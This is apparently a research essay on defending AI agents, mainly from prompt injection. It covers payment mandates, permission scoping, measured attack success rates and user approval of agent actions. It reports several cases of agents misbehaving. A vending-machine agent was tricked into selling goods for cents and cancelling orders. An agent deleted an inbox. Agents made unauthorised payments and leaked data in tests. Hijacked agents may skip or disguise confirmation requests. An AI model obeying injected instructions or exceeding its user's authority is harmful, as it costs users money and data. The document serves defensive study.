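In the last case, the site doesn't ask for money, so there is no payment for the payment system to block. A thief who wants identity documents can bypass the payment protocols. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, which could include restrictions on which details may go to which company. But a wallet couldn't enforce such a limit on a form that doesn't pass through it. The browser, or whatever software stores the passport details, would have to enforce it.

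### Permissions for a single task

Payment mandates apply the principle of least privilege to payments, and software can enforce the same principle for an agent's other permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 primary sources on how to do this. It argues that permission should be decided when an agent calls a tool (an operation such as searching a mailbox or making a payment). Software can then check whose authority the agent is using, for which task and on what target. A login at the start of the day establishes only a small part of this.

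For the Lisbon booking, developers could restrict the agent in four ways. First, they could limit which tools it can see. OWASP, for example, recommends a mail tool with no sending function. This agent needs only two tools, one to search mail and one to book flights.

Developers can also restrict what the agent passes to a tool. The booking tool might accept only the named airline and amounts up to $300, just as the mandate restricts payments.

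The data an agent receives needs limits too. If a search of her mailbox returned only the organiser's messages, or only the conference dates, the rest of her mail would never reach the model. This helps with the problem Parkinson and colleagues raised, that a model retains what it has read after it loses permission to read more. It's also one of the few measures here that protect personal data.

Finally, an agent may pass part of a job to another agent. Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-designed system, authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. A second agent asked to compare fares should get the route and dates, but not access to the mailbox or the mandate. AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegating mandates between agents.

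These restrictions work best when an agent uses separate tools with clear names and inputs. They are harder to apply to a web agent, which mostly clicks and types, because it is difficult to recognise every "buy" button, as with Chrome. The effect of a click is much easier to determine on the website or in the payment system than in the browser.

### A test of task-based permissions

Choosing permissions for every task takes time, and few users or companies would do it by hand. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested in September whether a small model could do it for them. The system combines three checks. A fixed limit for each department removes permissions that its staff never need. A classifier then reads the task description and predicts which of the remaining permissions the task requires. Finally, a few rules block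 dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites, unless company policy allows the department to do both.

Noyan, an independent researcher, used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, from a set of 15. He trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. He also scored each permission's risk from one to three points, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points of exposure.

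| Permissions the agent receives | Average exposure per task | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31 points | None |
| Those its department may use | 22.35 points | 27.9% |
| Those its department may use and the classifier selects | 4.85 points | 84.4% |
| The same, after the rules on combinations | 4.85 points | 84.4% |

The gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is good evidence that limits based on job role give agents far more access than a typical task requires. Very little of the remaining exposure was unnecessary, since at the chosen setting the classifier granted on average only about half a point more than the tasks needed.

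But the score counts every permission the system removes, including those the agent needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With the department limits and the classifier together, 23% of the test tasks lacked at least one necessary permission, and the agent would have to fail or ask somebody for more access. This would still interrupt people far less often than having them approve every action. However, Noyan had decided beforehand that a system ready for use should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a necessary permission and reach a precision of at least 0.90, and no version he tested met both conditions.

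At the setting Noyan used to compare the two, Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission on 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small classifier alone. But it gave unnecessary permissions on 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the classifier. A company would therefore have to choose between more interruptions with the classifier and more exposure with Haiku.

The rules on combinations made no difference because the classifier never selected a forbidden pair. When Noyan considered an attacker who got around the classifier, the rules reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second permission, though he hasn't tested this.

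The test used only honest tasks, and none involved a consumer's card. The results therefore measure how much access the system removes, not how often it would stop an attack. The classifier also relies on the task description, and Noyan acknowledges that if an attacker can alter the description, the classifier will grant whatever access the altered version seems to need.

### When the limits record the wrong choice

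A signature proves that somebody approved the limits. It doesn't prove that the purchase was a good one, or that the limits matched what the user wanted. AP2's designers list this among their threats: a prompt injection may lead the agent to choose a malicious product or make a poor decision. Their answer is that the merchant's signature guarantees the details of the offer, and the user's limits bound the damage. For the traveller, that means a manipulated agent can waste up to $300, and the records will show that she authorised it. (Who should refund her is a separate dispute.)

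Honest merchants will also try to influence agents. In AP2's description of a typical purchase, the merchant can make special offers and suggest more expensive or additional items, which the agent should present to the user. If the user is asleep, the agent decides alone, and an expensive seat with extra legroom might satisfy the mandate.

The agent drafts the limits that the user signs, so it can make a mistake before any check begins. If it has taken the old conference dates from an early email, it may draft a mandate for the wrong flight. The trusted screen will display that mandate accurately, but the payment system can't check the conference dates, so the user has to notice the error. Preset limits therefore still depend on the user reading the mandate before she approves it, although only once per task instead of once per action. An agent might also request more access than it needs,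 which is a separate risk.

Task descriptions are often vague as well. "Sort out my trip to Lisbon" could mean booking just a flight, or a hotel and a train too. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) use the term "harmful misoperation" for an agent turning an unclear goal into an irreversible action that the user didn't intend. They offer a framework and don't measure how often this happens, but the inbox that OpenClaw deleted is the sort of case they mean. Software can't derive exact limits from a vague request, so it has to guess, ask the user, or set limits loose enough to allow different interpretations, which also gives a fooled agent more freedom.

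Vagueness is less of a problem for spending limits than for other permissions. "No more than $300" has the same meaning for the user, the wallet and the airline, but "read the messages that matter for this trip" is harder to define. In Noyan's test, the permission to read a database accounted for a third of the weighted excess access, because it covered both harmless and highly sensitive records. He recommends dividing such permissions more finely before building a better classifier.

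### Harmless permissions in combination

Even well-drawn limits may be unsafe in combination. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is too narrow a test for agents because it considers each program's permissions separately. An agent that can't make payments may be able to influence one that can, and an agent with no access to sensitive files may be able to approve access for others. Parisel instead proposes "least autonomy", a test of how much authority an agent gains when its permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence.

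He proposes a way to calculate this. A company arranges its resources as a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, departments at depth 1 and teams at depth 2. The distance between two resources is:

**Distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)**

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Without the sensitivity factor, two resources in different departments are 1/2 apart, and two in the same department but different teams are 1/8 apart. Each additional level of depth divides the distance by four, while sensitivity can at most double it. The distance for a link between departments is therefore always greater than for a link inside one.

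Suppose an AI travel agent can write itineraries to a folder in its own department, and a finance agent reads that folder. The finance agent can also read payment records and approve payments. The payment records have a sensitivity factor of 1.75, so the distance between them and the folder is 1.75 × 1/2, or 0.875. If the company's threshold is 0.5, the method marks the travel agent as able to influence the finance agent and counts payment approval as part of the travel agent's effective autonomy. A review of the travel agent's own permissions would show only that it can write to a folder.

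This matters because agents may accept another agent's output without checking it, as they did in the six agencies' hypothetical procurement example. But Parisel's method only identifies combinations that deserve a closer look. A link between two agents isn't evidence that one can control the other, and the results depend on a threshold that each company chooses. He illustrates the method with an example company and doesn't test whether it predicts real attacks. A company with many connected agents might also find that nearly everything is linked.

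Payments raise a similar problem. Surapani and colleagues identify two main gaps in current systems: enforcement while an agent is running, and limits on the combined effect of separately authorised actions. If the traveller has 20 active mandates of $300 each, she could lose $6,000 without any payment exceeding its limit. AP2 recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates and notify them about purchases, but its budget limit applies to each mandate separately. To cap the total, she would need a limit on the card or account behind all 20.

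## How often hostile web content still takes over an agent

Spending caps and narrow permissions limit what an attacker gains by taking over an agent. How much users need these limits depends partly on how often attackers succeed. Supporters of all three positions accept that nobody can rule out prompt injection, but they disagree about whether it has become rare enough to let an agent work in a signed-in account.

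The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Published rates have fallen a lot since mid-2025. But companies test different products in different ways, so similar percentages often measure different things.

### The 2025 results

In July 2025, OpenAI reported how often ChatGPT agent resisted attacks. On artificial web pages that it read as text, the model ignored irrelevant or malicious instructions 99.5% of the time. OpenAI also tested the visual browser, basing the tests on weaknesses that its red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had already found. In those tests, the model ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time.

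Attacks aimed at stealing data worked more often. The model resisted 78% of attempts to extract information already in its conversation, but only 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the information first. Attacks of the second kind matter most when the agent is signed in to an account such as a mailbox, which contains plenty of information to fetch. OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, did better on both tests when running on the o3 model (80% and 75%). All these tests covered only the model. ChatGPT agent also had filters, monitors and confirmation requests, which might have stopped some of the attacks.

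A month later, Anthropic reported on its pilot of Claude for Chrome. In 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, 23.6% of attacks succeeded before Anthropic added new defences, and 11.2% succeeded afterwards. On four separate browser-specific attack types, such as attacks using form fields that people can't see, the defences cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran all the tests in an autonomous mode, so the results don't include any protection users get from approving risky actions.

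Willison called the remaining 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He had trouble imagining that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. One successful attack in nine attempts is clearly too many for an agent that can read a mailbox, but his standard of complete reliability is harder to accept because few security measures meet it.

### A harder test for the same model

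In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its attacks to the target. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. It succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone and 1.4% against the model with improved safeguards. The safeguards included probes that scan a page for signs of an attack before the model acts on its content.

Anthropic later ran the same model on a new test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards from November 2025. The safeguards had prevented more than four-fifths of the otherwise successful attacks on the old test, but only about a twentieth on the new one. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic also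 changed some of its settings between the tests, but the gap is large enough to show that a low rate depends mainly on the attacks in the test and may not hold for new ones.

OpenAI said in December 2025, while describing new defences for its Atlas browser, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said the nature of the problem made it difficult to guarantee that defences would work every time. OpenAI planned to find attacks before outsiders did and make them harder to carry out. Its own attack software can read the target model's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outsiders. The software had found attacks that steered the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps.

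OpenAI's statement is compatible with a very low attack success rate, although it is sometimes quoted as an admission that browser agents can't be made safe. OpenAI expected its defences to keep reducing the risk, but the same post repeated the advice to use logged-out mode where possible, which suggests OpenAI didn't yet think the rate was low enough to ignore.

The type of task also makes a large difference. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported in February 2026, all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had broken through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

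### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The most detailed recent figures are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Both companies used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions to attack AI agents. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something harmful, such as leaking private data or making an unauthorised payment. The benchmark covers coding, computer use and other tools, so it isn't specific to web browsing.

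| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts** | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| **Attacks in the test set** | 1,130, from early 2026 | 1,810, from early 2026 and April 2026 |
| **Added safeguards** | Off | On |
| **Previous model on the same set** | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, averaged over the harmful behaviours in the test. The chance for a single attempt is lower, so 8.5% is not the share of poisoned documents that fool the model. For Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15.

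The companies used different sets of attacks, so the table doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which both companies tested, scored 20.0% on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's, so OpenAI's set seems to be harder, although Sol's safeguards may also have differed between the tests. Anthropic also tested its own model without added safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with them. Comparing each model with its predecessor on the same set is fairer, and both companies' models improved a great deal.

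Anthropic has also published a browsing test, which put Claude in 129 environments where the model was certain to see an attack and gave the attacker ten attempts in each. Without added safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 31.5% and 81 environments. When Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards, which combine the probes with automatic review of each action, no attack succeeded against Opus 5.

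This result led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of the attacks a user might meet, a result of zero would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of environments (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). They weren't, since real attackers choose whatever works. Anthropic's launch page for Claude in Chrome also reports an attack success rate of 0.3% for another model, Claude Fable 5, with the same kind of safeguards, although all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

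The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. His view seems closer to the evidence than the claim that Opus 5 solved the problem.

A model's rank also depends on the test. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 was more resistant than Claude Sonnet 5 (2.6% against 5.9% in 15 attempts). The order reversed in the browser test without safeguards, where 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Someone who chose a model for a web agent using only the Gray Swan results would have picked the model that was more vulnerable in the browser.

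OpenAI's internal figures for Astra look better than its result on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which OpenAI found could break into GPT-5.1 in many more scenarios than human testers could. But OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so the Gray Swan result is probably a better guide to how Astra handles attacks from other sources.

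GPT-Red also got an agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in a test, not the probability of a breach in ordinary use.

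### The missing figures for Gemini

Google has published much less. VentureBeat compared the labs' safety documents in 2026 and found no prompt injection figures from Google for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic reports a result for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its system card but warns against comparing it with the other models' results, because participants in the competition had developed some of the attacks against the Gemini model.

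Google doesn't seem to have published an attack success rate for Gemini 4 either. PromptArmor, which sells AI security products, claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have succeeded against a version called Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resisted every other benchmark tried on it, but PromptArmor has an interest in saying its own is the hardest.

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the company tests auto browse, its agent in Chrome, on a private copy of the web with thousands of simulated sites. The agent visits what look like real addresses, and software redirects it to the simulated pages. This is meant to stop the model from noticing the test and behaving differently. The method is sensible and addresses a weakness that might affect other companies' tests, but it doesn't show users how often attacks on auto browse succeed.

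### What a small rate adds up to

A low rate for each attack can become a high one over many attacks. Let p be the chance that a hostile page takes over the agent, and n the number of hostile pages the agent reads. If p is the same for every page and the outcomes are independent, then:

**Chance of at least one takeover = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each hostile page has a 1% chance of taking over the agent, the agent's chance of resisting 100 such pages is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one page succeeds is therefore about 63%.

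| Chance per hostile page | 10 hostile pages | 100 hostile pages | 1,000 hostile pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The formula counts only hostile pages, and most pages aren't hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 10,000 contains an attack and that an agent reads 100 pages a day. It would meet an attack about every 100 days and, if p is 1%, be taken over about once in 27 years. A user could reasonably accept that risk, but the company selling the product should worry about it, because a million such users would have about 100 takeovers a day.

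The assumption of independence matters too. The table below compares the formula's predictions with measured results, using figures from VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
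| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula predicts too many successes every time because some situations are much easier to attack than others, and an attack that has failed 50 times in one situation will probably fail there again. Anthropic's test of Opus 5 operating a computer is an extreme case. The attacker had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. The formula predicts a 66% chance of at least one success in each scenario, but all of the roughly 15 successes came from just one of the 14.

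This is good news for someone whose agent faces repeated attacks in a situation it handles well, but less so when an adaptive attacker looks for the weak scenario and concentrates on it. Attacks in that scenario succeeded about 7.5% of the time, nearly 14 times the average rate. The average therefore understates the risk once an attacker has found a weak point, at least until the developer fixes it.

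Anthropic's tests give the attacker some advantages. In the computer-use test, the attacker could practise on the exact scenarios used, while a real attacker usually doesn't know what task the user has set or what else is in her browser. These rates may therefore overstate the danger from an ordinary criminal, but they are little help in estimating the danger from a patient one with an untested method.

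At current rates, hostile web content is unlikely to take over the traveller's agent during any one booking, such as her flight to Lisbon. That makes it reasonable to let a well-protected agent use an account whose loss would do her little harm. The case for giving it her main mailbox is weaker, because a single successful attack could give the attacker access to her other accounts.

### Better training and its limits

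Developers usually strengthen a model by collecting attacks that work and training the model to resist them, but a bigger collection doesn't necessarily help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools on the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three new attacks.

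The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. At its worst, it fell for an attack in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The test was small, and the researchers had chosen tasks where simple attacks had already worked, but they found the same pattern in three of their four setups. They think the attack tools tended to find one successful trick and reword it thousands of times. A company's claim to have tested its agent against thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the attacks differ from one another.

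The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Testing only those attacks would have missed most of the remaining risk, because attackers who revised their attacks over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

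PIPETTE training didn't make the model less useful. With no attack present, the model completed 64.95% of tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% it completed before the training. PromptGuard, a filter that detects attacks, blocked slightly more of one type of attack than PIPETTE did, but it discarded whole emails and documents that looked suspicious, including information the agent needed. With PromptGuard, the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks during that attack. Such a filter protects the user's data and money, but an attacker could use it to stop the agent from working.

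### Keeping the plan away from the page

All these defences require a model or a filter to notice that something is wrong. Another approach is to design the system so that a successful deception can't do much. Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known example. Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software:

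1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out.
2. The second model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and extracts the values the program needs. It can't use any tools.
3. The ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks every action against a security policy.

In the Lisbon booking, the program might find the organiser's email, extract the conference dates, search for fares and book a flight. A hidden instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox can't add that step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never receives the email. The instruction might influence the second model, but that model can't send anything. The policy could also stop the program from passing private messages to the airline.

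CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add actions to the program and that data goes only where the policy allows, even if an attacker finds a new way to manipulate the second model. It doesn't guarantee that the extracted information is correct, so a malicious email could still supply the wrong dates and cause the program to book a flight for the wrong week. Someone also has to write a good policy, and if it refers too many decisions to the user, the problem of constant approvals returns.

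CaMeL's defence caused a fairly small drop in completed tasks. It solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The drop would probably be larger for a web agent. AgentDojo gives the agent tools with known inputs, such as one that sends an email, so a model can plan the job in advance. A web agent often has to read a page to find out which buttons exist and what to do next, and CaMeL doesn't let its first model read the page.

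### Two powers out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three powers in any one session:

- It can process untrusted content.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, Meta says a person or some other reliable check should supervise the agent. The rule covers payments as well as data theft, as does the wider version of the lethal trifecta that Parkinson and colleagues use.

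The Lisbon booking needs all three powers, though the traveller could divide it into separate sessions. In the first, an agent with no way to send anything out could read her email and give her the conference dates. In the second, an agent with no accounts could compare fares. She would then approve the payment or make it herself. The sessions have to be properly separate, and only the dates should pass from one to the next, because passing on the whole email would also pass on any instruction hidden in it.

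The rule makes private data much harder to steal, but it doesn't make every pair of powers safe. An agent that has no access to private data but reads hostile pages and can change things might still post abuse on a public forum. Meta gives no figure for how many tasks would fail under the rule. Users would certainly lose some convenience, since many tasks people want from a web agent need all three powers.

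### Limiting the agent to certain sites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that a browser agent can carry data between sites. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) says this finding "should end the debate" about whether such agents are ready. That conclusion is too broad, because Chrome's two lists of permitted sites (one for reading, one for clicking and typing) don't rely on the agent to recognise an attack.

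Suppose the traveller asks the agent only to compare fares, and a hostile comment on a travel site contains instructions to open her mailbox and copy a message into a form. If her email service isn't on either list, the browser should block the agent from opening it, however convincing the comment is. This limit works against new attacks as well as old ones, provided the lists are right.

It protects her less when she asks the agent to find the conference dates in her email and then book the flight. Her mailbox now has to be on the list of sites the agent can read, and the airline's site on the list of those where it can type. A hijacked agent could type her emails into a form on the airline's site, and an attacker would receive them if Chrome had accepted a fraudulent airline as relevant. The lists also don't prevent a wrong payment on a permitted site.

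Google hasn't said how many tasks fail because of these limits. Their effect probably depends on how predictable the task is. Buying a ticket from a named airline requires only a few sites, while finding the cheapest fare may mean visiting several that neither the user nor the browser expected. The agent may miss the best fare if Chrome refuses to add those sites, but adding them too easily gives an attacker more places to send the user's data.

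## Whether user approval prevents harm

OpenAI and Google rely on user confirmations to stop mistakes and attacks that get past an agent's other defences. This works only if the agent asks before it acts and the user notices what is wrong. OpenAI's tests suggest that its agents now ask before nearly every payment. Anthropic's tests suggest that people approve most of the dangerous actions an agent proposes. However, its testers were supervising a coding agent, and a payment may be easier to judge than a line of code.

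### Whether the agent asks

In July 2025, OpenAI measured ChatGPT agent's confirmation recall, which is how often it asked the user before taking actions that needed confirmation. The agent asked 91.0% of the time, about the same as two versions of OpenAI's older agent, Operator (90.8% and 92.1%). It did better when more was at stake, asking before every payment, every change to permissions, such as who could open a shared document, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI said the overall figure was an underestimate because many of the actions counted as failures were not failures.

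There was much less evidence on personal data. OpenAI manually tested the agent on eight tasks where it might easily share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. But an agent that failed a quarter of such tasks would still pass all eight about 10% of the time. In the Lisbon booking, the user therefore had good reason to expect the agent to ask before paying, but less reason to expect it to ask before entering her passport number in a form.

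OpenAI later replaced the test with what its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls an improved version, so the newer scores aren't directly comparable with the 91.0%. The table also includes the next model's result, taken from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Test | Payments | High-stakes messages | Overall or general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
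| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2026 version | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 version | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 2026 version | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 version | 100% | 98% | 94% |

A later model, GPT-5.6 Terra, may have done slightly worse. It asked before 98% of payments, according to an unofficial summary by Tabbit.

High recall doesn't show that an agent asks only when it should, because an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI treats needless questions as a fault. Its checks for deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.4 included unnecessary confirmation requests, which it had found in GPT-5.1.

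With GPT-5.4, OpenAI also changed how its models learn when to ask for approval. It used to train a single set of rules into the model. It now trains the model to follow a written policy supplied with its instructions, so the company can correct a bad rule without retraining. OpenAI said this would also let users set stricter rules of their own, but it didn't offer that option at the time.

OpenAI tested how the written policy affected GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated workplaces with vague instructions and easily confused files. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. It did less to protect data. Sol's rate of leaks fell from 14.1% to 8.8%, while Astra's stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

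OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so the rate of unauthorised purchases in real use should be lower than 4.3%. But the result shows that an agent with near-perfect recall on one test can still make unauthorised payments on another. An agent can ask for approval at the right moment only if it recognises that it is about to go beyond what the user wanted, which is harder when the request is vague.

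An attacker may also try to stop the agent from asking, as the "mailbox hygiene" email did to Claude in 2025. OpenAI tested this on dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra and read new email as it arrives. In each of 100 test runs, a dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker with full knowledge of the confirmation policy. None of the 16,600 attack emails got a dot to do anything unauthorised, such as forwarding mail or diverting a payment. In the runs OpenAI inspected, the dots often held back from the risky action and told or asked the user.

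Human testers had more success, finding weaknesses in how dots sought confirmation, including before disclosing sensitive information. OpenAI rewrote the policy in response and reports that the new version fixed the problems in the scenarios it tested, even when the user had told the dot never to ask for permission. Some known weaknesses remain, though OpenAI says exploiting them usually takes a lot of preparation.

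### Whether the user notices

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful user will approve 97. By comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes for whole tasks, so they evidently read some requests more closely than others. But people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at noticing danger.

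To test whether users refuse dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

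Fatigue explains only part of this, since testers missed roughly five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Perhaps they were already in the habit of approving, or didn't understand what they were reading.

People may supervise their own agents better than the testers in this study did. The testers were paid to work in an artificial environment, with none of their own files or money at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify a product that prompts users for approval less often. On the other hand, the testers were professionals, and people usually take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them.

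The study's implications for web agents are less clear. A shell command can be long and obscure, while "pay this airline $300" is short, and most people are careful with their own money. A web agent that asks only before consequential actions might also interrupt its user once or twice in a booking, compared with dozens of times in a day of coding. The 13.6% figure therefore should not be applied directly to payments, and it would probably be higher for rare, clearly worded payment requests.

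Some mistakes are also easier for the user to notice than others. If an agent picks the wrong week for a trip to Lisbon, the user can easily spot the error on the confirmation. The user is less likely to notice that the agent chose a $300 fare over a $180 one, because the confirmation shows only the $300 fare. A fake airline with a plausible name is harder to spot than the wrong week but easier than the more expensive fare.

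Many people also stop the agent from asking for approval. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off, so even users who would have read them carefully had none to review.

Experienced users let agents run without manual approval more often. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was over 40% for people with 750 or more sessions, according to a summary on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki. In a text reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to trust building gradually,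 but notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to suit them. The increase may also reflect people who disliked the agent giving up before their 750th session.

These users still supervised Claude, and the rate at which they interrupted it rose from 5% to about 9% with experience. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which can work for code they can later restore. It works less well for a payment, which may go through before anyone steps in.

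### Combining the two

A simple calculation shows how much protection a confirmation gives. Let p be the chance that an attack gets the agent to attempt something harmful, r the chance that the agent asks first, and d the chance that the user catches the problem when it does. Then:

**Chance of harm = p × (1 − r × d)**

Suppose p is 5%, r is 0.91 (the overall figure for ChatGPT agent) and d is 0.5 (an assumption). Confirmation then stops 0.91 × 0.5, or 45.5%, of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the chance of harm falls from 5% to about 2.7%. The next table varies d and also shows what happens if the agent always asks.

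| Chance that the user catches the problem | Harm if the agent asks 91% of the time | Harm if the agent always asks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 requests) | 4.77% | 4.75% |
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | 4.38% | 4.32% |
| 50% (assumed) | 2.73% | 2.50% |
| 90% (assumed) | 0.91% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 0.45% | 0% |

If users catch only 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, making the agent ask every time would lower the chance of harm by just 0.06 percentage points. Raising the catch rate to 50% would lower it by about 1.7 points. Developers whose agents already ask in nearly all the cases where they should would therefore gain more by making requests rarer and easier to read. Google's practice of handing the user the shop's own checkout page may help.

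The formula optimistically assumes that an attack doesn't change r or d. OpenAI measured the 91% on an agent that nobody was attacking. A hijacked agent might skip the question or describe a payment to a thief as a booking fee, so an attack could lower both r and d. For attacks like Ayush Paul's, which used only ordinary links, r is effectively zero.

### Software in place of the person

Automatic review spares the user most approval requests. In the version of Claude Code that Anthropic first described, a fast filter checked each potentially risky action, and a slower check reconsidered whatever the filter flagged. The reviewing model received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or any text from web pages, so neither of these could directly influence its decision.

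Its measured error rates vary enormously with the test:

| What the reviewer had to judge | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
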